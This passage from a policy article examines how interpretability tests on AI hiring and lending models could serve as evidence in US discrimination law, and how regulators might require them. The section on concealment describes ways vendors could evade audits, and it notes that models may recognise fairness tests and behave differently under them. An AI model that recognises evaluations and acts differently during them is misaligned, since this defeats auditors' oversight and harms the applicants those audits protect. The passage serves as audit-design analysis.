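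The rule is also a long way off. The evidence committee revised it in May 2026 after mixed public comments and recommended no action for now. Its parent committee agreed in June and sent the draft back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. The evidence committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*.

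### "The model knew her race"

Evidence that passes Rule 702 can still fail under Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Probe results are good candidates for exclusion because jurors who hear that "the model knew her race" may well conclude that it rejected her because of her race, as they might with a recruiter who had secretly looked up an applicant's ethnicity. But that recruiter presumably intended to use the information, while a model may encode race only because it has learned to process text.

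The case for admitting the probe is stronger if the company has told the jury that its software cannot identify race. The probe then bears directly on a disputed claim, and excluding it would leave a false statement unanswered. The judge could admit it to rebut that claim and instruct the jury not to treat it as proof of why the applicant was rejected. She could also forbid witnesses to say that the model "knew" or "saw" anything, and require plainer wording, such as "a separate program could predict applicants' race from the model's calculations". The expert should also report how well the same program did on an untrained network.

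A causal test carries less of this risk because it does concern the reason for the score. Jurors could still confuse that reason with the employer's intent, so a judge might have to explain that a disparate-treatment claimant needs to prove both. The danger is smaller when there is no jury. Judges usually decide Title VII disparate-impact claims, while age claims can go to a jury, so in a case like Mobley's the same expert might have to explain the same result to a judge and a jury.

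## Should auditors and regulators require internal tests?

If the law required companies to test their models and disclose the results, claimants would have less to dispute in court. The main US rules on automated decisions concern outcomes, such as the share of each group that gets an interview. Some scholars want regulators to ask how much a model's decisions reveal about race or sex, and others want regulators to require tests of the model's internals. Requiring companies to probe every model would be a mistake, because nearly all models would test positive. Requiring a causal test once a company's decisions show a disparity has a stronger case.

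### What US rules measure now

Federal agencies have used the four-fifths rule since 1978, when they adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. They divide each group's selection rate by the highest rate for any group, and treat a result below 80% as evidence of disparate impact. An employer that approves 60% of men and 40% of women fails, because 40 / 60 is 67%. The earlier screener, which scored only experience, selected 69% of men and 31% of women for interviews, so it would also fail, with a result of 45%.

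New York City applies similar arithmetic to hiring software under Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in 2023. An independent auditor must calculate the ratios for sex, race and combinations of the two, and the employer must publish a summary. The law sets no passing score and does not cover age or disability. The auditor works from a list of decisions and applicants' groups, so she can't tell whether the software penalised women or only counted years of experience.

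### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces fair-lending law, then applied this policy to credit. Its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) abolished the "effects test", under which Regulation B had recognised disparate impact. The rule was published on 22 April and took effect on 21 July. The bureau reasoned that the credit statute lacks the kind of wording about effects that the Supreme Court relied on in employment and housing law.

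Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is still unlawful if it functions as a proxy "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on protected attributes. Suppose a lender's model learned from old decisions to mark down certain neighbourhoods because of their racial make-up. A causal test could help show that the neighbourhoods function as a proxy, but nobody designed them as one. If the lender read the test results and kept the model, an applicant could argue that it "applied" the proxy with the required intention. The lender would rely on *Feeney* in reply.

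The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, and most of them opposed the change. Several opponents warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. The bureau replied that proxies and pretexts remain unlawful, and that disparate-impact liability could discourage lenders from using AI to extend credit to more people. It left the courts to decide whether statistics alone could establish disparate treatment.

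Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began the first in May. The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule in the meantime, and written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed the second on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Even if the rule survives, mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* adds that several states allow such claims too, and that courts rather than the bureau will decide what the credit statute means.

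The Justice Department also wants to narrow disparate impact in hiring. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) advises the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, to accept almost any job requirement that isn't irrational or arbitrary. Claimants would have to prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, rather than an outside factor. They would also need evidence of an equally effective alternative that causes less disparity. The office sees disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent, not as a separate wrong.

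The four-fifths rule may also lose its federal backing. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would rescind the interpretive parts of the Uniform Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the plan had gone to the White House for review. The federal personnel office removed the Guidelines from its own hiring regulations on 31 July, though NT Lakis, in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, expects limited effect on private employers.

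As agencies stop relying on outcomes, evidence about what drives a model's decisions becomes more valuable. Under the old credit rule, an applicant could point to approval rates of 60% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants, and the lender might have to justify the practice behind them. The new rule also requires the applicant to show that someone intended to disadvantage Black applicants, either openly or through a proxy. A causal test can establish that race affected the decisions and help investigators identify who was responsible.

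### State rules

California's employment regulations, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's discrimination law, including disparate impact, to automated decision systems. A court can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how thorough and recent the tests were, and what the employer did about the results. The regulations don't prescribe a particular test, so an employer that found a gap and investigated it with a causal test could cite that in its defence.

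Texas's AI statute, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the statute. A company that discovers a violation through its own testing may have a defence, which gives companies some reason to test.

Colorado's 2024 statute would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintentional discrimination. Farahany, a law professor, wrote in 2025 that the state had postponed the statute until June 2026 because nobody could work out how to implement it. Colorado repealed and replaced the statute in May 2026, before those duties took effect.

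Other states are defending disparate impact. Fourteen attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights law in lending, employment, health care and other fields (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has a new disparate-impact rule, but mortgage lenders have asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it pushes them towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

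### Finding the cause and a better alternative

A claimant can prove a disparity without examining a model's activations, but the activations can help with the rest of a disparate-impact claim. Under Title VII, the claimant has to identify a practice that causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. If that defense succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

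Suppose a screener selects 30% of white applicants and 18% of Black applicants, a ratio of 60%. An expert neutralises the race direction, using the employer's prompt and files, and the rates change to 29% and 26%, a ratio of 90%. Random edits of the same size leave the gap near 12 percentage points, so she has traced most of the disparity to information along that direction. If the edited screener predicts job performance as well as the original, the claimant can propose it as an alternative.

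That last condition is hard to meet. Karvonen and Marks checked their edited hiring models on a general-knowledge test, which doesn't show whether the applicants the models selected would do the job well. Nguyen and Tan's race subspace stopped working properly when only the layout of the applications changed. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) examined 15 US enforcement actions and private lawsuits. According to the paper, fairness research has failed to address practical problems such as how to find an equally accurate but less discriminatory algorithm.

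If neutralising race barely changes the gap, the expert can test other possible causes, such as a penalty for time out of work or for living far from the office. An employer might then drop a penalty that is irrelevant to the job, which would be easier to defend than an adjustment that depends on race.

Swisher doubts that claimants can isolate a cause when a model combines a hundred features and the disparity comes from their interaction. Kim and Eisler (2026) are more optimistic in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, arguing that biases are easier to measure in an algorithm than in a manager's "holistic judgment" because an algorithm's practices are specified and its outputs are reproducible. Language models are less reproducible, since they often score the same file differently on repeated calls. But an expert can average over many calls, whereas nobody can rerun a manager's decision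 with one fact changed.

Title VII also reduces the problem that Swisher describes, because a claimant can challenge a whole decision process as one practice if nobody can separate its parts for analysis. Internal tests could work against a claimant, because once an expert can separate the parts, the employer may insist that the claimant identify the part responsible.

### How much may a decision reveal?

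Swisher wants courts to presume discrimination when a model's classifications share too much information with a protected attribute. His measure is mutual information, the amount by which learning one fact reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))]

X is the applicant's group and Y is the decision. p(x,y) is the share of all applicants who belong to group x and receive decision y, while p(x) and p(y) are the shares who belong to that group and who receive that decision. The sum covers every combination of group and decision. With two groups of equal size and a yes-or-no decision, the result ranges from 0 bits, when nothing about the group can be inferred from the decision, to 1 bit, when the group can be inferred with certainty.

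Take 1,000 men and 1,000 women, with approval rates of 60% and 40%. Approved men and rejected women each make up 30% of all applicants, while rejected men and approved women each make up 20%. Half the applicants are men and half get approval, so p(x) × p(y) is 0.25 in every case:

I = 2 × 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.25) ≈ 0.03 bits

Swisher offers 0.1 bits as a possible ceiling. The employer in this example fails the four-fifths rule but stays well below that ceiling. The table gives more cases, all with equal numbers of men and women.

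| Result | Four-fifths ratio | Shared information | Over 0.1 bits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of men and 40% of women approved | 67% | 0.03 bits | No |
| 69% of men and 31% of women interviewed | 45% | 0.11 bits | Yes |
| 80% of men and 20% of women recommended | 25% | 0.28 bits | Yes |
| 2% of men and no women interviewed | 0% | 0.01 bits | No |
| A category that matches sex 90% of the time | Depends on its use | 0.53 bits | Yes |

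The measure has advantages. An auditor can apply it to a model that sorts people into categories, such as "warehouse" and "reception", where there may be no selection rate to compare. She doesn't have to find which feature is responsible. A company over the ceiling would have to justify itself, which makes sense because it has data that the claimant usually lacks.

But the employer in the fourth row interviews only men and rejects 99% of applicants, and a rejection reveals almost nothing about an applicant's sex. Popular employers reject most applicants, so some of the most discriminatory ones could stay under a fixed ceiling. Swisher suggests dividing by the uncertainty about the protected attribute to make results comparable, but with two groups of equal size that uncertainty is 1 bit, so the division changes nothing.

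The ceiling could also encourage the wrong fix. The screener with rates of 69% and 31% exceeds it even though it considers only experience. The two-headed network described earlier gives women four extra points and interviews half of each group, so its decisions carry no information about sex. It would pass, although it uses sex and may violate the ban on group cutoffs.

A regulator could avoid this mistake by comparing applicants with the same qualifications. Among applicants with exactly three years of experience, the first screener interviews everyone, so its decisions share 0 bits of information with sex. The two-headed network interviews all the women and none of the men, so its decisions share 1 bit. But the regulator would then have to decide which qualifications are legitimate, and Swisher's simpler test is partly meant to avoid that dispute.

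Fagan has proposed a rival test that compares how strongly a tool acts as a proxy with how strongly the available alternatives do, though he also wants lawmakers to cap that strength. A comparison would depend less on one arbitrary number than a cap would. Either approach may face a constitutional challenge. Swisher argues that a cap constrains a system's design without classifying any individual by race, but the Office of Legal Counsel considers even a race-neutral change intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

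### Why the ceiling would fail on activations

Swisher applies his test to a model's outputs. A regulator who wanted an internal version might apply the same 0.1-bit ceiling to activations, but that would flag almost every model. A probe's guesses can't contain more information about sex than the activations do, so the probe's accuracy sets a minimum for how much the activations contain. If a probe classifies 90% of men and 90% of women correctly, the activations share at least 0.53 bits of information with sex. An accuracy of 69% for each group would be enough to exceed the ceiling.

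If regulators limited how accurately probes could recover sex from a model before a hospital had to justify using it, the image models that Kim and colleagues tested on X-rays would almost certainly exceed the limit. Probes easily recovered sex from those models, but removing that information hardly affected their diagnostic performance. A hospital would have to justify such a model even if sex affected none of its diagnoses.

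Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use also measures shared information, but it avoids this problem by requiring the proxy to influence the decision. Swisher can leave out influence because he measures the decision itself, but a regulator who does so when measuring activations tests only whether the model encodes the information.

### When should a causal test be compulsory?

Tripathy and Buckmann want regulators to require internal tests alongside output tests, because their mortgage model treated names alike but reversed many decisions under steering. A regulator could instead rely on outcomes alone, which fits the case for disparate impact in the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Disparate Impact as Uniquely Relevant in the Age of AI*. A third option is to require a causal test only after a disparity appears.

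To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that 200 of 1,000 hiring models use sex in their decisions, as in the earlier example. Of these 200, 160 produce a disparity between men and women. So do 240 of the other 800, perhaps because they reward experience. A causal test again detects 80% of the models that use sex and wrongly flags 5% of the others. Both rates are the same for models with and without a disparity.

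| Requirement | Models tested internally | Flagged, and use sex | Flagged, but do not use sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe every model | 1,000 | 198 | 760 |
| Causal test on every model | 1,000 | 160 | 40 |
| Outcome test alone | 0 | 160 | 240 |
| Causal test after a disparity | 400 | 128 | 12 |

Requiring internal tests only after a disparity appears cuts the number of tests by 60%, and 91% of the models flagged this way do use sex. But this policy misses 72 of the 200 models that use sex, while testing every model misses 40. Some of those 72 will be like the two-headed network, which treats men and women differently but selects them at equal rates. A regulator could catch many of these by also ordering a causal test when a matched-pair test on the employer's own prompt finds a gap. Matched-pair tests cost little and don't require access to activations.

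The 240 models in the third row aren't necessarily lawful, either. They don't use sex, but they reward experience, which may still have an unjustified disparate impact if the job doesn't require it. A negative causal test should therefore end only the inquiry into whether the model used sex.

A routine internal test is easiest to justify when another program will take the model's activations as input, as in the earlier example of a lender that builds its own credit model on them.

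### Cost, labels and concealment

Probes are inexpensive to run, but a small business that rents screening software could hardly run a reliable causal test inside the model. A more practical rule would require the vendor to run the internal tests on each version, and employers to repeat only the matched-pair tests with their own prompts. If the vendor rents its model from a developer, the rule would also have to cover the developer.

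The need for sensitive labels is a bigger problem for outcome tests than for causal ones. An auditor needs to know the race or sex of real applicants to calculate selection rates. For a matched-pair test, she can write the applications herself, and Karvonen and Marks computed their race and gender directions from invented cases. She would still need some real applications to check that the results hold for real applicants.

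Labels are becoming harder to obtain in the United States. The EEOC (2026) proposed in July to end the reports in which employers count their workers by race and sex. Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex*, reported in December that the commission had voted 2–1 to end them. The reports left out rejected applicants, but the agency had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

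Lenders often have to estimate applicants' race from other data. Some asked the CFPB to confirm in its new rule that they could keep doing this to check their own compliance, but the bureau declined. The law firm Husch Blackwell still thinks the bureau signalled that they can, and advises them to continue. The EU, by contrast, expressly lets companies process sensitive data to detect bias, under strict conditions.

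The best reason not to regulate encoding itself is that vendors could conceal it. A vendor could erase most of the linear information about sex from its screener, as Askari and Golnari did with an X-ray model, and pass a test based on linear probes while still using sex in a non-linear form. It could also use sex in an early layer and discard it before the layer that the auditor checks. Neither method would let the vendor pass a sound matched-pair test, because women would still get lower scores than otherwise identical men.

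Companies can manipulate causal tests too, for instance by choosing a prompt that produces no gap. Models may also recognise an obvious fairness test, as the ones Vohra and Ravikiran tested often did. The regulator or an independent auditor should therefore choose the prompts and files, include candidates of different quality, and keep some files secret until the test.

Part of Swisher's plan would help with this. Before using a system for important decisions, a company would have to give an agency its training data, list of inputs, model design and test results, and the public could comment. If the company had prepared tests for a regulator, it would also find it harder to withhold them by claiming they were legal advice. In hiring cases, Swisher would give the agency's role to the EEOC, but the EEOC is abandoning its own guidelines on disparate impact, so for now a state such as California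 is a more likely place to start.
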